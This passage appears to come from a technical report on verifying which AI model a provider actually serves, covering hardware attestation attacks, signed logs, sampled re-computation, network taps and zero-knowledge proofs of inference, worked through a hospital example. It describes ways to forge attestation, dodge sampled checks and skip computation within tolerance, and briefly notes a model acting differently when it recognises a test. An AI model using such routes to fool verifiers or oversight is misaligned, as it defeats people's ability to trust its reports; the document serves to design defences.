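Two lines of the hospital's claim therefore need rewriting. The claim excludes "physical attacks on the chips", but an interposer sits beside a memory module without touching the processor, so the provider and the hospital could disagree about whether the exclusion applies. "Physical access to the servers, including memory and cables" is safer. The claim also assumes that "the chip makers' signing keys are secret". TEE.fail exposed the key inside one server even though Intel's root key stayed secret,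 so the assumption should cover every attestation key that the verifier accepts.

### Attacks that need only software

A provider's administrators can attempt some attacks remotely. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes one in which a malicious host misleads AMD's security processor during start-up and can then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* that the attack worked every time and that AMD has issued fixes for three generations of processors.

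Two more attacks on SEV-SNP followed in November. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that both expose data in protected virtual machines, and that Mior can also change their memory and forge attestation reports. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counts more than 200 vulnerabilities in that month's bulletins from Intel and AMD, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes were still pending.

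These flaws are less of a problem for a standard than the memory attacks because firmware can fix them, but the fixes arrive slowly. AMD received the Fabricked findings in August 2025 and published its guidance in April 2026. If the hospital received 10,000 answers a day from an affected server, it received about 2.4 million during those eight months, each with evidence that somebody already knew how to forge. Keeping a flaw secret until a fix exists is sensible, but relying parties can't react during that time.

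Operators can't always install a fix as soon as it is published. AMD's firmware fix for Mior is dated 12 August, but AMD planned to give server makers the full platform firmware only in December, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, and providers then have to wait for their server makers. A patch deadline should therefore start when the operator can obtain the fix. From the day an attack becomes public until the operator installs the fix, the verifier should give affected machines at most a "warning" grade, even if the operator is not at fault.

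Setting a deadline for fixing side channels is harder because nobody expects to close them all. *SNPeek* is an open-source toolkit for measuring what a malicious host can infer from SEV-SNP machines, and *TDXRay* does similar work on Intel's TDX. AMD calls the techniques known and out of scope in its two bulletins on this research, also titled *SNPeek* and *TDXRay*. It recommends writing software whose timing doesn't depend on secrets, and its Zen 5 processors have features to counter some of the leaks.

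Chuang and colleagues still recovered a signing key on Zen 5 from software written that way, because their interposer read the memory traffic directly. For the hospital, an ordinary side channel threatens the privacy of patients' questions much more than the identity of the model, but a leak of the key that signs receipts threatens both.

### When an update restores trust

Raising the minimum firmware version is a real remedy only if a machine with old firmware can't pass itself off as updated. AMD designed SEV-SNP with this in mind. Each chip holds a secret root seed, *s*₂₅₅, and derives a seed for each lower firmware version by hashing:

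*s*ₖ = *H*(*s*ₖ₊₁)

In simplified form, firmware version *k* receives only the seed *s*ₖ and derives its signing key from it. An attacker who breaks version 4 can hash *s*₄ to get the seeds for versions 3, 2 and 1. Getting the seed for version 5 would require reversing the hash function, which is infeasible. A hospital that requires version 5 is therefore safe from keys stolen under version 4.

All of this depends on the root seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract it from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Whoever has the seed can compute the key for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet, so no later update restores trust in that chip.

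AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack relies on an earlier flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware has blocked that flaw since 2021. Newer firmware doesn't stop the attacker Shen and Qin assume, who controls the server and can reinstall an old version. A provider's administrators can do this. A verifier that receives a report from one of these processors can't tell whether the firmware version in it is genuine. Claims meant to hold against administrators should exclude the whole generation of processors.

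### Revocation and what it can recover

A standard needs a different response to each kind of break. If the flaw is in firmware and the root seed is safe, the verifier raises the minimum firmware version it accepts. If one chip's key has leaked, the verifier stops accepting that chip's certificate. If the weakness is in the hardware design, the committee has to stop accepting the whole product line as support for the stronger claims, which will upset providers who have just bought it.

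Revoking a single chip works only if somebody notices that its key was stolen, and a report forged with that key looks like a genuine one. A verifier can at least record the site where it sees each chip identity and investigate duplicates. Short-lived attestation results also help. If results expire after 24 hours, a revoked chip can stay in use for at most a day after the verifier learns of the revocation.

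After attestation fails, secrecy claims are harder to restore than identity claims. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers took attestation keys from an outdated SGX machine and could then obtain the keys that protect films on Blu-ray discs. Suppose a thief used a forged report to get the key to a model's weights from a key broker. The broker can reject the forged identity the next morning, but the thief already has the weights. The hospital, by contrast, can trust new answers again as soon as the provider moves to secure machines.

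A stolen key also casts doubt on old receipts. Whoever has it can sign a receipt today and date it last March, so an auditor can't trust the date on a receipt found in the provider's archive. Receipts are more reliable if the hospital stored them on arrival or the provider fixed them with a public commitment before the theft.

### Valid reports that mislead

Attestation can fail even when the chip and its keys are intact. SC Media's brief, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that include attestation evidence. An attacker could cause a client to verify a legitimate server but encrypt its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system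 for WhatsApp, among others.

The hospital's exchange depends on such a tie at step 7, but a committee shouldn't assume that the tie stops every diversion. The standard should name an exact protocol and require a published formal analysis that covers cases where one machine is compromised. The IETF's SEAT working group is building formal verification into its standards for these connections.

Trust in the supplier is harder to replace with a test. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a SEV-SNP user has to trust that AMD put no back door in the silicon and distributes authentic certificates. A hospital is probably safer trusting AMD than trusting each provider separately. A government that distrusts the chip maker's home country may reasonably refuse to trust the chip, and would need methods that don't depend on it.

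Even with an honest supplier and a sound protocol, a perfectly attested server can run a model that recommends the wrong dose.

### Levels named after the attacker

A claim that holds against a remote intruder may not hold against the owner of the building, so a standard could define four levels, each named after the strongest attacker it covers. In the table below, each level adds to the measures of the previous one. The last column applies each level to the hospital's claim that every answer comes from the release in manifest 7c1e….

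| Level and attacker | Extra measures | Does the claim hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remote intruder, without control of the firmware or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) | Start-up and runtime attestation; fixes within 30 days | Yes |
| 2. Administrator who controls both but can't touch the servers | Independent verifier and code review; fixes within 7 days; key revocation; no chips with exposed root seeds | Yes, except while a known forgery attack remains unfixed |
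| 3. Visitor with a few minutes at the server | Guarded site; list of accepted chips; tamper-evident enclosures; inspection on delivery; two people at every visit | Plausibly, if somebody independent runs the site |
| 4. Owner of the building, or a government that can compel the owner | Enclosures that erase their keys when someone opens them; outside inspectors | No |

The deadlines are starting points for negotiation. They differ because a remote intruder has to break into the host before using something like Mior, while an administrator already has access to it. An intruder who takes over the baseboard management controller could move from Level 1 to Level 2, so providers that claim only Level 1 should still protect that controller well.

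At Level 1, if an intruder steals a password and loads a cheaper model, the manifest's hash changes and the verifier rejects the server. At Level 2, the reviewed software and its measurement stop the operations manager from the earlier example from serving a quantised copy, as long as the machine is sound. In mid-November 2026, the manager of an affected AMD server could have used Mior to forge the measurement, so a verifier should have given that server a warning whatever its report contained.

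Guarding a site adds little at Level 3 unless the verifier has a list of accepted chips. If the verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, a cheat can buy one server, extract its key off-site and use the key to sign reports for a whole data centre. With a list, the cheat has to get to a listed machine at the guarded site. A service with 31 servers and two processors in each would have 62 processors to list and guard.

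Several schemes aim to show who controls a machine or where it is. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. *TEE Anchor* has an organisation vouch for its own machines, on the reasoning that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a virtual machine is running in a known data centre, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting location checks or chip lists.

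All these schemes depend on whoever vouches for the building. If the provider rents its servers from a separate cloud company, a dishonest provider would need help from that company or from a bribed technician. If the provider owns the building, it is vouching for its own guards, which doesn't add much assurance. In that case, the hospital should treat the provider as a Level 4 attacker, although one dishonest employee without access to the server room is only at Level 2. The certificate should therefore name the building's operator.

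Guards and seals must also catch short visits. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that someone can install their device in minutes and then run the attack entirely from software. They list technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as possible routes. An annual inspection would miss a device that a contractor installed and removed between inspections, unless the seal over the memory showed that someone had opened the server.

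### Sealed hardware: flexHEG

Level 4 needs hardware that can resist tampering by its owner. One proposed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), has three parts. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks that its work follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering. An update mechanism lets the parties change the rules or repair mistakes after delivery.

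In the hospital's case, the guarantee processor could check the weights against manifest 7c1e… and sign the receipts itself, so nobody would have to trust the provider's own software to do either. The enclosure would have to surround the main processor's memory as well as the AI chip, because all four interposer attacks went through that memory. If someone forced the enclosure open, it could erase the signing key, and the server could no longer produce valid receipts.

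The update mechanism is the most delicate part. It is needed to fix flaws like Fabricked in the guarantee processor, but whoever can sign an update can also cancel the guarantee, so no single party should be able to approve one alone. The power to update the processor also raises fears of surveillance and remote control, which an enforcement scheme would have to address.

Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, researchers who advocate the design, have proposed spending about $30 million over three years to develop it. That is cheap for research on which the strongest claims may depend, but it wouldn't cover deployment. For illustration, if the added parts cost $500 per AI chip, fitting them to 100,000 chips would cost $50 million, plus the cost of slower repairs.

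Immaturity is a more serious objection than cost. Banks already keep keys in small devices that erase themselves when someone opens them, but an AI server gives off far more heat, needs many fast cables and breaks down much more often. For each repair, a trusted person would have to open the enclosure, reseal it and certify the result. A chip maker also has to manufacture the guarantee processor, so a relying party that distrusts chip makers would have to trust one more chip. Publishing the design would let outsiders look for mistakes, but it wouldn't prove that the factory followed the design.

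The timetable is also a problem. A three-year programme that started in January 2027 would end in December 2029, and chip makers would then need time to build the results into products. Servers already in use would stay unprotected unless somebody developed an enclosure that could be added to them.

As of late 2026, flexHEG still appears to be a research proposal, with no product for providers to buy. DDRop shows that ordinary servers haven't gained equivalent protection in some other way. A committee can still define Level 4 now by specifying the attacker and the break-in tests that an enclosure must pass. It can then withhold certification at that level until a product passes those tests.

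## Signed records, repeated computation and zero-knowledge proofs

No server on sale in late 2026 can reliably keep its signing key from the owner of the building, so the hospital can't rely on attestation alone against a provider that owns the building. Other kinds of evidence don't depend on secrets inside the server. They range from a signature on a file, which takes almost no computation and shows little, to a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, which takes dozens of times as much computation as producing the answer.

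### Signing models and recording how they were made

The Coalition for Secure AI published guidance on signing models in November 2025. OASIS Open's announcement, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), describes three stages. First, a developer signs its model files so that anyone who receives them can detect changes. It then links signatures into chains so that a recipient can trace a model's origins. Finally, it adds structured statements that software can check against a policy. The provider's servers could then refuse to load any release without the laboratory's signed test report.

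Signing works well against an outsider who swaps a file during a download. It protects the hospital less against the provider, which holds the signing key. In that case, signing mainly gives the hospital a record to use in a dispute, because the provider can't easily deny having signed it.

A signature on a program also doesn't show which source code the program was built from, so it can't link the source the reviewer read to the file the server measures. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, addresses this gap with provenance, a record of the source and build process behind a file. At Build Level 1, the record only has to exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build scripts, so a developer can't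 easily forge the record. A committee could require Level 3 for the serving software, preferably from a build service that the provider doesn't run.

Training a model resembles building a program, but nobody can confirm a training record by repeating the training. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that identical code and data can produce different weights, and that repeating a large run would be very expensive. Their proof of concept, AICert, used a server's Trusted Platform Module to tie the training code and data to the resulting weights. It covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it. It also couldn't detect poisoned data, because a hash identifies a dataset without showing whether it has been poisoned.

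### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the log is the best proof available in production today. But whoever runs an ordinary log can edit it, and request logging is off by default on Amazon's Bedrock service.

A Merkle tree makes later edits to records detectable. Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, use one to combine evidence about an AI system's hardware, libraries and weights, and the same construction works for a log of answers. The provider hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root, so the root commits the provider to the whole log.

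Suppose the log holds eight answers and the hospital wants to confirm that its own, number 5, is among them. The hospital hashes its copy to get *h*₅. The provider sends three other hashes: *h*₆, the hash covering answers 7 and 8, and the hash covering answers 1 to 4. The hospital then computes

*h*₅₋₆ = *H*(*h*₅ ‖ *h*₆)

*h*₅₋₈ = *H*(*h*₅₋₆ ‖ *h*₇₋₈)

*root* = *H*(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₈)

and compares the result with the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so proving one record among a billion takes 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes.

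A standard has to specify the hash tree exactly. When a level has an odd number of hashes, Sun and Evans's algorithm pairs the last one with itself, so a log containing A, B and C has the same root as one containing A, B, C and C. A provider could exploit this to dispute how many records it committed to. A committee should copy the construction used in the public logs of website certificates, which avoids this problem. Each record should also include a secret random number, because otherwise anyone could guess a short answer such as "yes" and confirm the guess by hashing it.

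The provider can use a similarly short list of hashes to prove that today's log begins with yesterday's entire log, and therefore that it has only added records. The provider could still show the hospital one log and an auditor another. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing each root, provided that customers reject roots without those signatures.

The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has designed an architecture for services of this kind. An issuer, such as the laboratory, signs a statement and submits it. The service checks the statement against registration rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which the hospital can check offline. The service doesn't verify that the statement is true, but if the laboratory later issues a contradictory report, both remain in the log.

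Apple uses a public log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. It publishes the measurement of every production software release in the log, and a customer's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurement appears there. Apple could still publish a malicious release, but researchers could find it in the log, and Apple couldn't secretly run different software for one customer. The hospital's verifier could apply the same rule to the provider's serving software, though a stolen attestation key would defeat this check.

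A log that nobody can edit may still be incomplete. The hospital can catch omissions that affect it by checking that each of its signed receipts appears in the provider's tree. If it receives 10,000 answers a day, each day's proofs would take up less than 10 megabytes, even in a log of a billion records. An investigator who holds no receipts can't check for omissions this way.

### Checking by repetition

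A log commits the provider to one account of what happened. A verifier can check whether that account is true by repeating some of the computation.

The provider first commits to all of the day's records, including the prompts, answers, settings and random seeds (the starting values for the model's random choices). The verifier then picks some records at random. The provider reveals those, and the verifier re-runs them with the committed weights and compares the answers. If the provider knew the selection before committing, it could falsify only the records that would not be checked.

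If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of records are false, a verifier who samples 300 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* samples, where *f* is the fraction of false records. This number hardly depends on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample, so a larger service needs a smaller share of its records checked. The hospital's verifier could check ten answers a day and reach 300 in a month.

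A sample of 3,000 records has about a three-in-a-million chance of including a single false record among a billion, and raising that chance to 95% would require checking 950 million records. Sampling can therefore catch an operations manager who sends a share of the traffic to a cheaper model, but is unlikely to catch an intruder who alters one patient's answer. The commitment still helps in the second case, because if the patient comes to harm, investigators know which record to open and can re-run it.

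The formula also assumes that every check gives the right result. If a re-run catches only half of the false records, the verifier needs twice as many samples. False alarms add up over many checks, as in the earlier example of a daily test, so a failed record should get a slower, more exact second check before anyone alleges fraud. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, adds that even a cosmic ray can cause a mismatch, and recommends agreeing on an investigation procedure in advance.

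Some schemes don't need a verifier to choose the samples. The one in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) can derive the selection from a hash of the provider's own commitment. A dishonest provider could then alter its records slightly and hash them again until the selection missed the false parts. To keep the chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰ even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, Song takes 105 samples from each of three pools. By default, this guarantee applies only if the provider falsifies at least half of the computation. Lowering that threshold to 10% takes 691 samples per pool. An independent verifier who supplies the random choices after the commitment needs far fewer samples, so a standards body should prefer that arrangement where such a verifier exists.

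Deciding where to repeat the work is harder. The verifier's machine needs the weights and customers' prompts, and developers of closed models won't hand over their weights. The machine would therefore probably have to stay inside the provider's data centre, with attestation or guards to protect both sides. The working draft suggests dividing the job so that the verifier doesn't need to trust a fast and complicated GPU. A small trusted device gives the GPU the inputs but not the provider's claimed result, then compares that result with the GPU's output. The GPU can produce a matching output only by doing the computation.

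### Why honest repetitions disagree

A GPU rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

GPUs split long sums into pieces. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that the results can change with the software and with the batch, the group of requests that the GPU processes together. The hospital's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service was. The differences in the sums are tiny, but when two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

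Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of operations. According to the working draft, the Verde system did this with 32-bit numbers and produced bit-for-bit identical results on several Nvidia GPUs. Most services use numbers with fewer bits because they are faster to compute with, so providers may resist this approach.

Other methods allow for small differences. *DiFR* (2025) compares the provider's tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed. It detects 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the chance that a test rates a random cheating sample as more suspicious than a random honest one. If the provider also supplies compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, two tokens are enough. Cai and colleagues' text classifiers, which couldn't detect quantisation, had neither a trusted copy nor the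 seed. A standard that adopts such a test still has to set a threshold, because an AUC doesn't give the rate of false accusations at any particular threshold.

TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) also fingerprints internal values, and the paper reports no false positives or false negatives in its tests. Error-free tests don't rule out a small error rate. By the sampling formula, a method that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error.

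Song checks single operations, using the provider's committed inputs to each, so rounding errors can't accumulate from one operation to the next. Tests on five models gave no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks, most of them matrix multiplications. If the blocks were independent, that would put the true rate of false rejections below about two in a million.

Any tolerance wide enough for honest rounding also lets through shortcuts that change the results less than rounding does. Song estimated how much computation a provider could skip by ignoring parts of a prompt that barely influence the answer. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the provider could skip at most 12–15% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34–55% for prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Checking one additional internal value lowered these limits to 6–8% and 19–37%. The hospital might never notice a difference in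 the answers, but it would be paying for work the provider hadn't done.

### Capturing evidence from the network

Sampling can test only what the provider has committed to, so a provider could secretly train or serve another model and leave that work out of the log. Network taps make such omissions harder because they record traffic directly from the cables.

In the working draft's design, a passive splitter divides the light in an optical fibre and sends a copy to a small device with fixed circuits. The device hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. The provider keeps the traffic and recomputes the hashes to check that the device isn't leaking anything else. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the provider must supply the matching traffic to machines in a sealed environment inside its own data centre. The machines re-run the work and release little more than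 a verdict. Missing traffic, or traffic that doesn't match its hash, counts as a failure.

For inference, the taps could monitor only the links into and out of a group of a few hundred AI chips. A training run may span a whole cluster, so the taps would have to either surround a much larger group or record the far heavier traffic between chips. In both cases, the site also needs guards and inspections, because data could pass unrecorded through any cable without a tap. An unlisted link would undermine the limit on outbound data in the earlier example in the same way.

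*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists taps among six largely independent ways to verify such agreements. Taps could work with existing chips, a big advantage over waiting for new ones. But researchers still need a way to confirm, from the traffic between chips, that a cluster ran only the declared work. Baker and colleagues expect states could evade both taps and chip-based checks until research makes substantial progress. The working draft's target is for the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Spending that much might be reasonable for a treaty between governments, but a hospital's contract seems unlikely to require such equipment.

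### Proving an answer without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here, the provider would prove that it has weights matching a published commitment, and that a precisely defined computation with those weights turns this prompt into this answer. The hospital could check the proof without a copy of the weights or a trusted machine in the data centre. It wouldn't have to trust the chip maker either, so memory interposers and stolen attestation keys wouldn't undermine the proof.

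To construct the proof, the provider's software (the prover) first replaces the model's floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, because a proof needs exact equations. Matrix multiplication is easy to express this way, since each output is a sum such as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …. Rounding needs an equation and a limit on one of its values. To show that 13 divided by 4 rounds down to 3, the prover supplies integers *q* and *r* such that 13 = 4*q* + *r*, with *r* between 0 and 3. Only *q* = 3 and *r* = 1 satisfy both conditions. For more complicated functions, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a table of permitted pairs.

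The number of equations is enormous. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion table lookups. The verifier can't check them one by one, but random tests can cover many at once. For example, to check a claimed matrix product *C* = *AB*, a verifier can choose a random vector *v* and test whether

*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*.

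This is much less work than multiplying *A* by *B*, and a wrong *C* almost never passes if the random numbers come from a large enough range. Solberg's system uses a more powerful relative of this test, the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one random point. The prover commits to its numbers beforehand so it can't adjust them to suit the test.

Small mistakes in the equations can invalidate the guarantee. Provers save time by working modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 7, the false equation 3 × 5 = 1 holds, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1. Solberg's prime is about 2 billion, and the system has to prove that no quantity grows large enough to make a false equation hold in this way. A hospital could not detect that such a limit was missing, so a standard that accepts these proofs should require expert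 review of the proof system.

### How long a proof takes

Until recently, researchers mostly built zero-knowledge proofs for small models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues worked with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed another system on three sizes of GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier prover, zkLLM, on a larger model.

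In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that the model produced each response. Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU.

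| Model and parameters | Measurement | Work proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion | Qu and colleagues' system, as reported by Solberg | One inference | About 22 seconds on a CPU |
| GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, 0.1 to 0.8 billion | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 16 tokens | 104, 222 and 526 seconds on 32 CPU threads |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | zkLLM | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Solberg | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU, without zero knowledge |
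| Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | FlashProve | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per request, in batches of 24 |

In these rows, zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long per parameter and token as Solberg's system, but the comparison is rough because the hardware and the amount of text differ.

If each request came to 1,024 tokens, one H100 running FlashProve would take about 26 hours to prove the hospital's 10,000 daily answers, so two GPUs would be enough. Checking each proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so three threads could keep up. The proofs are 18.78 megabytes each and would total about 188 gigabytes a day.

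One hospital might be able to afford proofs for all its answers, but a provider couldn't do this for everybody. FlashProve's overhead per GPU is about 72 times ordinary inference, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. A service with 30 servers would need more than 2,000 to prove every answer. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, which is little compared with the cost of a medical error but a lot compared with the usual price of an answer.

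### What the proof covers

Pogorelec describes FlashProve as proving that a specific model generated a specific reply. Solberg's description is more precise. By default, each proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional mode covers every token of a stored reply but accepts tokens that weren't the top choice. FlashProve also doesn't check whether the provider cut a reply short. Solberg's own system proves the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped.

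Both systems prove the integer version of a model, which differs slightly from the original. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top choice as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text and scores 1.4 percentage points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The laboratory must therefore test the integer version too if the provider serves it. If the provider serves the original but proves the integer version, honest answers will sometimes fail an exact check.

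A check loose enough to accept the differences between FlashProve's integer version and the 16-bit model might also accept an 8-bit substitute, which the hospital's claim forbids. The integer version picks a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Solberg found that common 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B differ from the original at only 4.5% and 6.1% of positions, though the comparison is rough because the models are different. Serving the integer version itself would remove the need to tolerate these differences. Solberg's software for doing so generates text as fast as ordinary 8-bit software when handling one request at a time, and at 79% of its speed when handling 32 at once.

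The systems also differ in how much they reveal about a model. Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them, or two days' worth at 10,000 answers a day, would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, and one 39-minute preparation covers about 16 million requests, or more than four years of the hospital's traffic. Even a proof's size can reveal something about a model's design. *NanoZK* (2026) avoids this by proving each part of a layer separately, in about 3.6 kilobytes whatever the layer's width, though its tests used very small models.

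FlashProve's designers proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the protocol rejects false statements and hides secrets. According to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The checking program deserves the closest inspection, because a bug in it could let a false statement pass. A bug in the prover can't make a sound checker accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights.

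Proofs of single answers also leave out much of what an AI product does. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a dishonest provider could invent the results of a tool, such as a search of a drug database, and feed them to the genuine model. The proof of the model's computation would still be valid. The proof also would not show that the provider had kept the patient's question private.

Proofs that take less computation provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to the model's internal values and reveals only those along randomly chosen paths through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and checking takes about 12, but each check exposes a few of the weights and may miss a false answer. Song tries to keep the weights secret while sampling the ordinary floating-point computation.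 So far this takes 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song hasn't yet proved that the method hides everything it should.

### Proving how a model was trained

Training a model takes far more computation than producing any one answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a zero-knowledge system for proofs of training, proves a challenge of 512 tokens in 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights takes roughly another two minutes per billion parameters. If a developer trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, one machine would need about 120,000 years to prove every 512-token piece at that speed.

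Sampling is more realistic. A developer could commit to 1,000 checkpoints during a run, and a verifier could repeat the training between randomly chosen pairs of consecutive checkpoints. Checking 30 of these intervals would take about 3% of the original computation and have a 96% chance of exposing a run in which 10% of the intervals were false. If only one interval were false, such as a short final stage that added a hidden behaviour, the chance would fall to 3%, so the verifier should always include the last few intervals. Baker and colleagues also want better tests for training code and data designed to fool partial repetition.

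### Choosing a combination

For a closed model, sampling and zero-knowledge proofs work better together than separately. Each day, the provider could commit to its log, let the hospital's verifier pick ten of that day's answers, and prove only those. At FlashProve's speed, 300 proofs a month would take one H100 about 47 minutes. The weights would never go to the verifier's machine, and the provider could also prove any answer that later came under suspicion. For this to replace attestation in the hospital's claim, the provider would have to serve the integer version that the laboratory tested, and the proof would have to cover the whole reply. No released system yet does that while hiding the weights of a model this large.

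| Method | Whom or what the relying party must trust | Cost | Secrecy | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed models and build records | The signer or build service | Very low | Reveals only what the signer states | In use |
| Public append-only log | Witnesses to the log, and people who examine its entries | Low | Good if the log contains only hashes | In use, for example at Apple |
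| Random repetition | The machine that repeats the work, and the completeness of the log | Roughly in proportion to the sample | That machine sees the weights and prompts | Usable for open models; awkward for closed ones |
| Network taps | Guards, inspectors and the verifier's own devices | Target below 10% of the monitored hardware | Only hashes and verdicts leave the site | Design and early research |
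| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | The mathematics and the checking program | About 70 to 95 times ordinary inference | Can hide the weights | Working prototypes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The mathematics and the checking program | Prohibitive for a whole frontier run | Can hide the weights and data | Research on small pieces |

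## What technical evidence leaves to auditors

Suppose the provider gives the hospital everything its claim requires. The laboratory's report names manifest 7c1e…, the servers pass attestation, and every receipt is valid. The hospital then has good evidence of which release answered its questions, but it still doesn't know whether that release should be answering them.

The laboratory might have tested the model with 500 multiple-choice questions in English about doses for adults. If a nurse asks in Spanish about a dose for a child, the answer comes from the same weights that passed the test and has a valid receipt, but the test result doesn't indicate whether the dose is right.

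Even a test with the right questions may show less than it seems to. By the same formula used for sampling a log, if the model gives no dangerous answers to 500 questions, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. At 10,000 answers a day, that allows up to 60 dangerous ones. Hardware can prove that the model was given 500 questions and failed none, but somebody has to decide whether 60 dangerous answers a day would be acceptable. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and checking its hash would not reveal this because the hash stays the same.

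Policies have the same problem. Suppose the provider went beyond its claim and proved that a certain file of filter rules was active all quarter. Even a sound proof would not show that the rules were sensible. The file might block every question containing the word "overdose", which would stop a nurse from looking up how to treat one.

Hashes, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs provide evidence that a particular test ran on a particular model, or that a particular policy was active. People still have to judge whether the test was good or the policy was wise.

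### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Those people first need a way to run their tests. Developers of closed models don't want to hand over their weights, and auditors don't want to hand over their questions, because a developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose putting both inside a TEE:

1. If the model is too large, a TEE makes a quantised copy and signs a statement linking the copy's hash to the original's.
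2. The auditor agrees the test with a regulator. The auditor and the provider then check the measurement of a second TEE and send it the encrypted test and model. It runs the test, releases a single overall score, and publishes a signed record tying the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. When a customer asks a question, the serving TEE loads the model only if its hash matches the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the question, the model and the score.

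This would strengthen the hospital's claim because the same TEE hashes and tests the files. The claim currently assumes that the laboratory hashed the same files it tested.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Knowledge score | Toxic answers |
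|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
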